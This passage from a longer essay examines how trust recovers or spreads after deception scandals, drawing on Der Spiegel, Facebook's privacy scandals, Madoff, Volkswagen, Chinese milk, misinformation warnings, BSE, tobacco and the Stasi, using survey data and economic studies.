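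Readers could easily justify staying with *Der Spiegel*. Even after the scandal, they trusted it on average as much as *Focus* and slightly more than *Stern*, so switching would have gained them little. The magazine had also published the evidence against itself, and it later adopted stricter rules for documenting research and opened an office for complaints about accuracy. Fehrle believes it helped that a new chief editor could investigate a failure that had happened under other people. She took part in that investigation and may be inclined to think well of its effects, but the sales figures are consistent with her view.

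### Three exposures at Facebook

Facebook's scandals are a harder test, because the company itself was responsible and the deception concerned how it treated its own users.

In June 2014 Adam Kramer, a Facebook researcher, and two academics published the results of an experiment on 689,003 users. For one week in January 2012 the company had hidden some of the positive or negative posts in people's news feeds to see whether their own posts would change. Their posts changed very slightly, and people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. Facebook had concealed the experiment rather than lied about it outright. It had asked nobody for specific consent, and it added the word "research" to its data policy only four months after the experiment. Despite widespread anger, the number of people using Facebook each month rose from 1.32 billion in June to 1.35 billion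 in September.

The second, more serious exposure came in March 2018, when *The Observer* and *The New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz that about 300,000 people had installed. Facebook's rules at the time let the quiz collect data about their friends too. Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million people. It had known of the problem since 2015 but had not told them. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy settings for years, because when people shared information only with friends, Facebook also shared it with the apps those friends used.

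In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure applied only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and the company pointed out that on most other problems more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. But six months earlier its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health, without mentioning the less favourable findings. The documents also showed that millions of prominent users were exempt from some of the normal rules, although the company had told its Oversight Board that the exemption system affected only a small number of decisions.

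### Trust and use after Cambridge Analytica

In 2017, the Ponemon Institute, a privacy research firm, found that 79 per cent of American Facebook users thought the company was committed to protecting their personal information. A week after the Cambridge Analytica reports, the share had fallen to 27 per cent.

| People using Facebook on an average day (millions) | Worldwide | US and Canada | Europe |
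|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 1,401 | 184 | 277 |
| March 2018 | 1,449 | 185 | 282 |
| June 2018 | 1,471 | 185 | 279 |
| September 2018 | 1,495 | 185 | 278 |
| December 2018 | 1,523 | 186 | 282 |

Trust in Facebook fell by about two thirds, but its number of daily users in the United States and Canada did not fall. In Europe it lost 4 million daily users between March and September, then regained them. Facebook attributed the loss to the European Union's new data protection law, which took effect in May and required it to ask users for fresh consent. The table would not show a small loss of users if new ones replaced those who left.

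A count of daily users can also miss a fall in reliance, because someone who cuts their time on Facebook from an hour a day to a minute is still counted. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in late April 2018, half of American users said their use of the site had not changed, a quarter said they used it less or had left, and a quarter said they used it more.

In a Pew Research Center survey in May and June 2018, 54 per cent of adult Facebook users in the United States said they had adjusted their privacy settings in the previous year, 42 per cent had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26 per cent had deleted the app from their phone. About a quarter had done none of these. Young adults were much more likely than older people to have deleted the app (44 per cent of those under 30, compared with 12 per cent of those aged 65 and over). Republicans and Democrats behaved much alike. The survey can't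 show how much of this was a reaction to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, because most of the year in question came before it and Pew had no earlier figures for comparison. The survey also left out people who had closed their accounts.

Another series suggests that people began leaving Facebook before the scandal, for other reasons. Edison Research found that the share of Americans aged 12 and over who used Facebook fell from 67 per cent in 2017 to 62 per cent in early 2018, just before the Cambridge Analytica reports, and then only to 61 per cent in 2019.

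The 2021 leak had no clearer effect on use. Facebook's daily users fell for the first time at the end of that year, from 1.930 to 1.929 billion, and the company blamed competition from services such as TikTok and higher data prices in India. Three months later it had 1.96 billion daily users. Yet in a *Washington Post* poll in November 2021, 72 per cent of American internet users said they trusted Facebook little or not at all to handle their data responsibly.

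Many Americans still use Facebook despite widespread distrust of social media companies. In 2023, Pew found that 77 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies to admit mistakes and take responsibility for misusing data. In 2025, 71 per cent of American adults used Facebook, compared with 68 per cent in early 2018. Its owner, now called Meta, no longer publishes separate user figures for Facebook, but more than 3.5 billion people a day used at least one of Meta's services in late 2025.

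There is a similar gap between use and trust for news on social media. In Germany, 34 per cent of adult internet users got news there in 2019, but only 16 per cent trusted it, according to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *News consumption on social media increases* (2019). People can get news there without necessarily trusting it, since they can come across it while looking for something else and check it elsewhere.

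### Why do people stay?

Part of the gap arises because the Ponemon question was about privacy, while people open Facebook to see photographs, messages and invitations from people they know. They can rely on it for these without trusting the company, much as readers of the invented *Harbour Gazette* relied on its tide tables. By 2018 Facebook had also stopped apps from collecting friends' data in this way, so users who left because of Cambridge Analytica left over a practice that had largely ended.

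A common explanation for why people stayed on Facebook is that it has no comparable alternative. Many Americans who tired of it already used Instagram or WhatsApp, which belong to the same company, and Google closed its own rival network in 2019. People do move when a close substitute exists. After WhatsApp announced a change to its privacy terms in January 2021, the messaging service Telegram reported 25 million new users in three days, though most of them probably kept WhatsApp as well. Lack of choice can't fully explain why audiences stay after media scandals, because *Der Spiegel* kept its readers despite having rivals on the same newsstand.

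Even for Facebook, alternatives matter less than one might expect. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the November 2018 elections. The median user wanted about $100 to leave for that period. Those who left spent more time offline rather than simply moving to other social media, and they became slightly happier. Weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group. Some of their earlier use was therefore a habit that the scandals had not broken. However, the experiment excluded people who demanded the most money to leave, and they may have depended on Facebook more.

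Users may also stay on a platform because their friends do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. Many students were using a service they wished did not exist, because being the only one without it would be worse. The experiment shows that people can keep using a service without approving of it. However, it covered two services popular with young people, and older Facebook users may be less afraid of missing out.

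The harm may also be too slight or too remote to notice. People in the emotion experiment could not have felt a change of one word in a thousand, and nobody knows which votes, if any, Cambridge Analytica changed. Joanne Hinds and colleagues interviewed 30 people in Britain after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Most had neither deleted their accounts nor rushed to change their settings, and they often thought targeted political advertising would work on other people but not on them. Thirty interviews are too few to show how common this belief is. Black men who heard about the Tuskegee study, by contrast, could picture the same thing happening to their own bodies.

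Facebook could test this explanation better than anyone because it has records of how much each person used the site. In April 2018 it began telling users whether Cambridge Analytica might have obtained their data. If people ignore a harm mainly because they think it happened to somebody else, users who were told their data might have been obtained should have reduced their use more than similar users who were not.

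In 2019, Nora Draper and Joseph Turow proposed a different explanation, digital resignation, in which people want to control what companies know about them but do nothing because they have concluded that they can't. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling with unreadable policies, confusing settings and soothing statements. In an earlier survey of about 1,500 Americans, Turow and colleagues had found that 58 per cent both wanted control over what marketers learned about them and accepted that they had little. However, agreeing with survey statements is easy, and resignation alone can't explain why many users changed their settings in 2018.

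### Telling indifference from dependence

Counts of daily users don't distinguish people who don't care about privacy from people who care but depend on the platform too much to leave. If an effective way to protect their privacy is free and easy to use, the second group should adopt it and the first should ignore it.

Apple provided something close to this test in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most users refused, and Meta estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. The refusals are evidence against simple indifference and fit digital resignation, because people who had seemed to accept tracking stopped it once they could do so with a single tap. But even a very weak preference could prompt someone to tap a button, so the refusals don't measure how much people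 cared.

Researchers could measure dependence better by asking users how much money they would want to leave a service by themselves, and how much to leave together with their friends. A user who wants $50 to leave alone but nothing to leave with friends stays because of the friends. A user who wants $50 in both cases either values the service itself or is used to it. Asking again some weeks after people have left would help separate these two explanations, because a habit should weaken with absence.

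The European Union's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, may provide another test of whether people who distrust Meta stay on WhatsApp because of their friends. The act requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival services that ask for it. Users who stay for their friends should then move to a rival, since they could still reach them. If the connection works well and people know about it but hardly anyone moves, habit or indifference will look like a better explanation than dependence on friends.

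### Fines, laws and hearings

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to an organisation that gets worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining in order to change it, which he called voice. When leaving is hard, people who have lost trust may support political action instead, and their continued use would be a poor measure of how strongly they object.

After the quiz show scandals, a Gallup poll for the network CBS found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted stricter regulation of television programmes, but far more of them wanted the networks to do it than the government, according to Broadcasting. Congress roughly followed that preference. It rejected proposals for wider federal powers over television, the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes, but in 1960 passed a narrower law that made it a crime to rig a supposedly genuine contest. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited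 practices in contests of knowledge, skill, or chance* (2017) sets the penalty at a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The networks, which had broadcast the rigged shows, became more powerful by using the scandal to take control of programmes away from sponsors.

Germany passed no comparable law after the Relotius affair. Der Spiegel suspended two senior editors during its investigation, as Dawn reported, and wrote its own new rules.

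Facebook faced far more political pressure. Zuckerberg testified before Congress for two days in April 2018. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, and to accept closer supervision of its privacy practices. It paid another $100 million to settle charges that it had told investors data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. It admitted no wrongdoing in either settlement. In 2022 it agreed to pay users $725 million to end a lawsuit over the same events.

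People disagree about whether the $5 billion fine was a real correction. It was by far the largest privacy penalty the commission had imposed, and Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. But two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because it put no real limits on the data Facebook could collect or on its targeted advertising business. Facebook's share price rose when newspapers first reported the amount, which suggests that investors had feared a harsher penalty.

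The scandals also helped change the law, though less than the hearings might suggest. In June 2018, California passed a privacy act that mentions Cambridge Analytica. Campaigners had started working for it before the scandal, but Facebook dropped its opposition to their proposal afterwards, in April. The European data protection law dates from 2016, so the scandal did not influence it. After Haugen testified in October 2021, senators of both parties promised to protect children online. The Senate passed a bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it. In 2023, more than 40 states sued Meta, most of them in a joint case accusing it of misleading the public about the dangers of its services to young people.

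## How far does distrust spread beyond the guilty source?

After the Relotius affair, trust in *Focus* and *Stern* fell almost as much as trust in *Der Spiegel*. If the scandal caused this, readers blamed two magazines for what a third had done. That could be a mistake or a reasonable guess about how German magazines work. Economists have measured the same kind of loss more precisely among investment advisers, carmakers and dairy firms.

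### When is one deceiver evidence about others?

One newspaper's fraud is evidence about other newspapers only if it reveals something they have in common. Falling sales may give them all the same incentive to print sensational stories. The same regulator may supervise them all and have missed the fraud. Or the fraud may show that fabrication is easier to hide than anyone thought, in which case any paper could have done it. But if the editor of the *Harbour Gazette* invented stories because of a private quarrel with the ferry company, readers have learned almost nothing about papers elsewhere.

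Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that 5 per cent of newspapers are deceptive, and a 10 per cent chance that 40 per cent are. The chance that any particular paper is deceptive is then 8.5 per cent. Proof that the *Gazette* is deceptive raises the probability of the higher figure to 47 per cent, and the chance that any other paper is deceptive to 21 per cent. A reader who already knew that exactly 5 per cent of papers are deceptive should not change their opinion of the others.

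An inquiry can reverse much of this. If it examines three other papers thoroughly enough to catch any deception and finds none, the chance that a fourth is deceptive falls to 11 per cent. If it would miss half of all deceptive papers, the chance falls only to 17 per cent. The calculation assumes that the *Gazette* was as likely to be investigated as any other paper. If investigators had searched fifty papers and caught only this one, that result would lower the chance that the others are deceptive.

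Distrusting other sources after one has deceived people can be reasonable at first, even if those sources turn out to be innocent. It is an overcorrection if people keep distrusting them after good evidence has cleared them, or if they never had anything relevant in common with the guilty source.

### How newcomers inherit a bad name

Distrust of a group can also make its members less trustworthy. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) shows how this can happen when people know the group's record better than each member's. In the model, some members are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when it benefits them. Anyone dealing with a member must choose whether to give them a valuable task, in which cheating would do great harm, or a safer but less valuable one.

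In a hypothetical group of reporters, 40 per cent never fabricate stories, 10 per cent always do, and 50 per cent are opportunists. Each year a tenth of all reporters leave and are replaced, but editors can't tell who is new. If a reporter has ever fabricated a story, an editor has a 50 per cent chance of knowing. Editors assign investigations only to reporters they are at least 80 per cent sure of, and give everyone else routine listings.

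As long as opportunists behave honestly, a reporter with no known offence has a 94 per cent chance of being honest. Editors assign investigations freely, and opportunists stay honest to keep getting them.

Suppose that for one year fabrication is so profitable that every opportunist does it. They keep fabricating afterwards because an editor may already know about the first offence, and further ones add no risk. The next year, even if all the new opportunists are honest, someone with an apparently clean record has only a 62 per cent chance of being honest. That figure rises as the guilty leave, but doesn't reach 80 per cent until the eighth year.

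An opportunist who joins in the first year after the scandal therefore faces at least seven years of listings, however well they behave. Suppose fabrication brings in 35 per cent of what an editor's trust is worth each year, and newcomers value next year's income at 85 per cent of this year's. Fabrication normally isn't worth the risk, but seven years of it are now worth 1.6 years of being trusted, while the later trust that a newcomer puts at risk is worth at most 1.1 years. So the newcomers fabricate too, those who join after them face the same choice, and confidence in a reporter with no known offence settles at 55 per cent.

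The editors in this example are right to withhold investigations at 55 per cent, although the honest reporters suffer for it. Even when the public judges a group's trustworthiness perfectly, the group may have little reason to improve.

Tirole also finds that a short crackdown can fail. If the authorities make cheating unprofitable for only one period, opportunists may resume as soon as it ends, because suspicion takes several honest periods to fade. He presents this as an example rather than a general law. The trap depends on editors being unable to tell newcomers from veterans who have hidden past offences, so newcomers might escape it if they could reliably prove that they are new.

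### Madoff's neighbours

Bernard Madoff's investment firm, a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with money from later ones, collapsed in December 2008. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) used a court list of more than 10,000 victims to study what happened to other investment advisers. Their difference-in-differences design compared 3,951 advisers by how many victims lived in the areas they served. They excluded every firm alleged to have invested with Madoff so that they could measure lost trust rather than lost wealth.

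Advisers lost an extra 4.9 per cent of the money they managed when their clients' areas had one standard deviation more victims per person. Advisers with more exposed clients were also over 40 per cent more likely to close. Bank deposits rose by about 4 per cent in postal districts with more victims. Gurun and colleagues estimated that clients withdrew about $363 billion across all advisers, and the victims' own losses could explain less than 5 per cent of this. An earlier version of the study, which Gurun summarised in 2016, estimated $430 billion, so the total is rough. The money had not returned four years later.

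Distrust after Madoff's fraud seems to have spread from person to person. Many of his victims were Jewish people and charities, and the withdrawals were concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations. The effect on bank deposits died out within about ten miles of a branch, which national news coverage can't easily explain.

The financial crisis happened at the same time, and Madoff's victims were older and richer than most investors, so their neighbours might have moved to safer investments anyway. But advisers in the two kinds of area had grown at similar rates before the fraud came to light, and the results held when Gurun and colleagues compared advisers in areas whose residents were similar in age, wealth and religion.

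People who lived near victims had little more evidence about other advisers than people elsewhere who read the same news, yet they withdrew more. Either the neighbours withdrew too much or the others too little, and a difference-in-differences estimate can't show which. The neighbours may also have learned something that newspapers conveyed less vividly, for instance that careful people they knew had checked Madoff and been fooled.

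A better test would consider how the fraud worked. An adviser can steal clients' money only if it has custody of their cash or securities, and about 35 per cent of the advisers in the study did. Investors trying to work out who else could commit the same fraud should have left those advisers and stayed with the rest. Gurun and colleagues found the largest withdrawals from the advisers most like Madoff's firm, which ran pooled funds and offered no financial planning. Avoiding pooled funds makes some sense, since clients find it harder to see what such a fund owns. But financial planning mainly brings an adviser closer to the client, which doesn't rule out theft.

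The withdrawals probably cost investors a lot of money. At least 27 per cent of the money withdrawn, or about $98 billion, went into banks. American shares returned 28 per cent in 2009, so investors missed gains of about $27 billion if they would otherwise have kept all of that $98 billion in shares for the whole year. By comparison, the court ordered $17 billion in restitution for the fraud itself.

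### German cars after Volkswagen

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) used difference-in-differences and a model of how buyers choose between cars to estimate the scandal's effect on the other German carmakers in the United States. Buyers valued these companies' cars at $2,057 less on average, and the companies' annual sales fell by 34.6 per cent.

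The loss given by the second figure is hard to see in the companies' sales reports. BMW sold nearly 10 per cent fewer cars in the United States in 2016 than in 2015, and Mercedes-Benz about 1 per cent fewer. Discounts and customers who switched from Volkswagen to another German make may have offset much of the loss, but if they did not, the estimate is too high.

Some of the suspicion later proved correct. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it too had cheated on diesel emissions. But Fiat Chrysler, which was not German, had settled similar claims in 2019. Buyers can easily group carmakers by nationality, just as people who blame all AI systems for what one of them did group them as "AI", but nationality was a poor guide to who had cheated. Whether a company made diesel cars would have been a better guide, because all diesel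 carmakers faced the same strict limits and predictable tests.

Sales by engine type could therefore separate the two kinds of spillover. If buyers were making a sensible inference, they should have avoided diesel cars from every country and kept buying petrol BMWs, which were most of the BMWs sold in America. A fall in sales of petrol BMWs would suggest that buyers were punishing German companies in general. Buyers could justify this as a judgment about German management only if they had evidence that German managers were less honest than others.

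### Chinese milk

In 2008 Chinese parents learned that infant formula contained melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk appear rich in protein. By the end of September the formula had made more than 53,000 babies ill and killed four. The biggest producer, Sanlu, had known of the contamination for months before it warned the public.

*Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) combined customs records with government inspection results. The export revenue of firms with contaminated products fell by 84 per cent relative to the national trend. The spillover to uncontaminated firms was 64 per cent as large, a fall of about 54 per cent. Other statistical methods gave estimates of between 50 and 74 per cent. Some countries had banned Chinese dairy products, which would have cut exports whatever customers believed, but the spillover was no smaller when the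 analysis excluded those countries.

Much of this distrust was reasonable at first. Inspectors found melamine in the products of 22 of 109 companies, according to Quartz's *Ten years after China’s infant milk tragedy*. The firms also shared a weakness in their supply, because small farmers pooled their milk at collecting stations where melamine could be added. Sixth Tone reports that 41 of the 372 stations supplying Sanlu had added it. A company that bought milk from similar stations was a risk even if its managers were honest, whereas one with its own farms was much safer. Comparing the exports of these two kinds of company would show how far foreign buyers distinguished between them.

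The treatment of cleared firms is harder to judge. Bai and colleagues found that companies the government had declared innocent did no better than companies it had not inspected. How much a clearance should have helped depends on how many contaminated firms the inspectors missed:

| Share of contaminated firms that inspectors missed (assumed) | Chance that a cleared firm was contaminated | Chance that a similar uninspected firm was contaminated |
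|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 3% | 22% |
| Half | 25% | 40% |

Cleared firms had no apparent advantage, though even a poor inspection should have given them some. Buyers had reason to discount what the government said, because Chinese officials had failed to catch the problem earlier and local ones had been slow to report it. Many buyers may also not have known which firms it had cleared, because foreign news reports, unlike Chinese ones, usually did not print the full list of contaminated companies. Few of the cleared firms exported dairy products, so the estimate for them is very imprecise and does not rule out a real advantage.

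Better information seemed to limit the damage. In places where people searched online relatively often for "Sanlu" rather than for the Chinese milk scandal in general, the spillover was about a third as large as elsewhere. As one would expect from Tirole's model, new firms also suffered more than established ones, which had their own track records.

Quartz reported that parents in China still distrusted local formula ten years later, despite much stricter regulation. Independent tests of Chinese and foreign brands in each of those years would show when the distrust stopped being justified.

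### Warnings that name no culprit

Buyers who knew Sanlu's name could direct their suspicion at that company. A general warning that some news is false gives people no specific source to avoid, so it can only make them more suspicious of all news.

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News*, compared general warnings with tags on individual headlines. When false headlines had no tag, 29 per cent of participants thought them at least somewhat accurate. This fell to 19 per cent when the headlines were tagged "Disputed" and 16 per cent when they were tagged "Rated false". The tags did not change how accurate participants thought untagged headlines were. The general warning modestly reduced belief in both true and false headlines.

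Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found that other interventions have the same problem as general warnings. They tested fact-checks, tips on how to recognise false news, and news coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones.

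A specific warning can also do harm if it is wrong. *Fake Claims of Fake News* reports that when researchers falsely labelled accurate news as misleading, participants found it less credible and discarded authentic information. Correct warnings, given after people had read the news, helped them reject errors, but only slightly.

Participants who doubted true headlines after a general warning may have been reasonable, because they see far more false headlines in these experiments than they normally would, and the warning is a hint that some are false. The same doubt does more harm outside the laboratory, where most news is accurate. To separate useful caution from overcorrection, researchers could show participants true and false stories in realistic proportions and pay them for correct judgements. Participants would earn more after a useful warning and less after one that only made them more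 suspicious.

### Is it worse to trust too little or too much?

In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022), Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that trusting reliable news too little is a bigger problem than believing misinformation. In their simulation, people gain by accepting reliable news and lose by accepting misinformation. Because misinformation is only a small part of what most people see, accepting reliable news slightly more often can do as much good as rejecting all misinformation.

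When most news is true, a warning about false stories can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose that 5 per cent of news stories are false, and that people believe 30 per cent of the false ones and 60 per cent of the true ones. Out of 1,000 stories, they wrongly believe 15 and wrongly reject 380. A warning that eliminated all belief in false stories would prevent 15 errors, but if it also reduced belief in true stories from 60 to 58 per cent, it would cause 19 new ones.

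One reply is that the errors are not equally harmful. If believing a false story does three times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the same warning is worthwhile because it prevents 45 units of harm and causes 19.

Another is that 5 per cent may be too low, because studies of misinformation usually count only stories that come from known unreliable sites or that fact-checkers have rejected. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated that stories fact-checkers had not flagged did 46 times as much to discourage Americans from getting vaccinated as flagged ones did. Many of the unflagged stories were factually accurate but misleading. Some came from mainstream newspapers, so more trust in mainstream news would not have protected readers from those.

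The argument also applies much better to innocent sources than to the guilty one. Given the proof of intent, about 29 per cent of the *Gazette*'s claims are likely to be false. The same warning, applied only to the *Gazette*, would prevent 87 errors in every 1,000 claims and cause about 14. At honest papers, where 5 per cent of claims are false, it would do more harm than good unless believing a false claim were clearly worse than rejecting a true one.

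Finally, the amount of misinformation, which the simulation treats as fixed, may depend on how suspicious people are. A rise of a point or two in trust would probably make little difference to publishers, but if readers believed everything without checking, fabrication would be much more profitable and more publishers would try it.

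## Why does trust return in some cases and not in others?

*Der Spiegel* kept its readers, and vaccination in Pakistan partly recovered, but Americans' trust in their government has never returned to its 1964 level. Three more cases help explain why outcomes differ. In Britain, people came to trust food regulation after years of misleading reassurance from officials. American tobacco companies lost trust for good reason, and health campaigners used the distrust to discourage smoking. In eastern Germany, people who had lived among more secret police informers were still slightly less trusting almost two decades after the secret police had gone.

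### British food safety after BSE

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that British vets first identified in cattle in 1986. The government took precautions in case it could spread to people, but ministers kept telling the public that beef was safe without mentioning that risk. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary announced that people had probably caught the disease from cattle. The human form, variant CJD, has since killed 178 people in Britain.

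A public inquiry reported in October 2000 that the government had misled the public about BSE but "did not lie", because it believed the risk was remote (The Irish Times, *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*). One member complained in Parliament that the inquiry had not settled whether ministers' misleading answers were intentional (Hansard, 2001). BSE is therefore a borderline case of deception. It gave people good reason to think that officials would hide a risk to prevent alarm, but less reason to think they would invent facts.

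The agriculture ministry had been responsible both for food safety and for promoting British farming. The Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, took over food safety and reported to health ministers. Its board meets in public. Suzi Leather, its deputy chair, told Just Food that the public has "a right to know what we know and what we don't". The law also lets the agency publish its advice to ministers, so a minister who wanted to play down a risk might now have to contradict advice that journalists could read.

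In March 1998, before the agency existed, McDonald and Langford surveyed 105 law students at the University of East Anglia for *Influences on Behaviour Towards Food-Related Health Risks* (1998). Only 33 per cent trusted the government and its agencies to make decisions about food safety, but 94 per cent said they would trust an independent agency.

The agency's later trust figures come from several surveys with different questions. The earliest figure below is from a minister's answer in Hansard (2002), and the 2008 and 2010 figures are from Atkinson's *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (2010).

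| Date | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Trust the agency (people who had heard of it) | about 80% |
| September 2008 | Rate it as an organisation they can trust (people who had heard of it) | 50% |
| December 2009 | Same question | 44% |
| March 2010 | Same question | 50% |
| Late 2022 | Trust it to make sure food is safe and is what it says it is | 78% |
| Mid-2023 | Same question | 69% |
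| March 2026 | Trust it (people who know something about it, different survey) | 60% |

The agency moved its trust question to another survey in 2008, so the table doesn't show that trust collapsed between 2001 and 2008. Atkinson warns that the two series are not comparable, and thinks even the dip in December 2009 probably came from the wording, order or answer scale of the questions. In March 2010, 63 per cent of people were confident in the agency's work on food safety, but only 50 per cent rated the agency trustworthy. Bryson and Purdon (2010), in *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*, attribute much of that gap to the different answer scales.

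The table also cannot show how much trust returned after BSE, because the agriculture ministry ran no comparable surveys before 2000. Worry about the disease did fade. FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003) reports that the share of people concerned about BSE fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 45 per cent in 2002. It was 16 per cent in March 2010, though in a different survey.

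The new agency may not fully explain why trust returned. Wales, Harvey and Warde (2006), in *Recuperating from BSE*, asked how the country at the centre of the crisis came to report the highest trust in food safety, and concluded that supermarkets' growing control over their suppliers also mattered. Deaths from variant CJD fell after peaking at 28 in 2000, so people might have stopped worrying even if the old ministry had stayed in charge.

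Concern about food can fade without reform. In 2013 British shoppers learned that some products sold as beef contained horse meat. The Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* reports that the share of people who named this as a worry without prompting fell from 5 to 1 per cent by 2014. The government did not set up a unit to investigate food crime until 2015. People may have stopped thinking about the scandal without regaining trust in the industry.

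### Tobacco companies and the "truth" campaign

In January 1954 American tobacco companies promised in newspaper advertisements to put people's health before their business and to cooperate with public health officials. For the next four decades they publicly disputed that smoking caused cancer, while their own scientists privately accepted that it did. Leaked papers revealed some of this in 1994, and lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages in 1998. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

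The public had no reason to trust the tobacco companies again, and distrusting them could save lives. In November 1998 the companies settled with 46 states, and the settlement funded an anti-smoking foundation. In February 2000 the foundation launched "truth", a national advertising campaign aimed at teenagers. The campaign showed them how the companies had marketed cigarettes and hidden the dangers, rather than telling them not to smoke. In one advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent the number of Americans tobacco killed each day.

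In 2005, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated the campaign's effect by comparing television markets that received more and less of the advertising. They used annual surveys of about 50,000 school students and adjusted for cigarette prices, state anti-smoking programmes and differences between the students. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, smoking among the students fell from 25.3 per cent in 1999 to 18.0 per cent in 2002, and would have fallen only to 19.6 per cent without the campaign. The campaign therefore accounted for about 22 per cent of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

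A second study, *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009), followed 8,904 young people from 1997 to 2004. It estimated that about 456,000 fewer young people started smoking between 2000 and 2004 because of the campaign. Neither study randomly assigned the advertising to markets, so local laws or school programmes could explain part of the difference.

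It is harder to show that distrust kept teenagers from smoking, because the advertisements also dealt with addiction and death. A review, *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, describes a comparison between states with and without aggressive campaigns against the tobacco industry. Young adults in the campaign states had 1.6 times the odds of agreeing that cigarette companies lie. If half of young adults elsewhere agreed, about 62 per cent would agree in the campaign states. *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages* cites evidence that the "truth" campaign affected smoking through such beliefs.

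The tobacco companies ran their own campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke". *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) found that young people who remembered the "truth" campaign were less likely to start smoking, while those who remembered the industry's campaign were more inclined to smoke soon. But the campaigns may not have caused these differences, because teenagers who already disliked smoking may have paid more attention to "truth", and those already tempted to smoke may have been more likely to notice the industry's campaign.

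The benefit may not last. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found no evidence that seeing the advertisements in the last year of school affected whether people had started smoking by age 19 or 20. Florida launched the original "truth" campaign in 1998. After it ended, teenage smoking kept falling at first, but by 2006 it had risen among those aged 16 or older, as Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010) report in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*.

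### Living among informers

In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, who reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied whether the resulting distrust persisted after the Stasi disappeared with the regime.

Counties with many informers may already have differed from others, so Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a Stasi district border. Each district office decided how densely to spy, while the central government set almost all other policy. The researchers used only the part of the difference in spying that came from the districts' different strategies. They assigned people to the county where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved.

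In the 2019 working paper, Lichter and colleagues report that an increase of one standard deviation in informers, about 14 more per 10,000 residents, lowered trust in strangers by 0.098 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 46th percentile. Interviewers asked about trust in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi's end. Political interest and the intention to vote were also lower where there were more informers.

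The finding depends heavily on the border comparison. Across all counties, people who had lived among more informers were slightly more trusting, perhaps because the Stasi recruited more informers where civic life was stronger.

Lichter and colleagues think the Stasi's spying itself did the damage, not the later discovery of its extent. Their evidence is that turnout was already lower in heavily watched counties in the 1990 elections, two years before citizens gained the right to read their own files. But turnout doesn't measure trust directly, and protesters began occupying Stasi offices in late 1989, so some of the revelations came before the elections.

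Unlike a dishonest newspaper, the Stasi had worked through people who stayed in the community after the Stasi closed. A resident who didn't know which neighbours had informed had some reason to be wary of all of them, much as editors in Tirole's model remain wary of reporters with no known offence. That reason weakens as younger generations replace older ones. The effects of surveillance were smaller among people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under it.

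### How organisations repair trust

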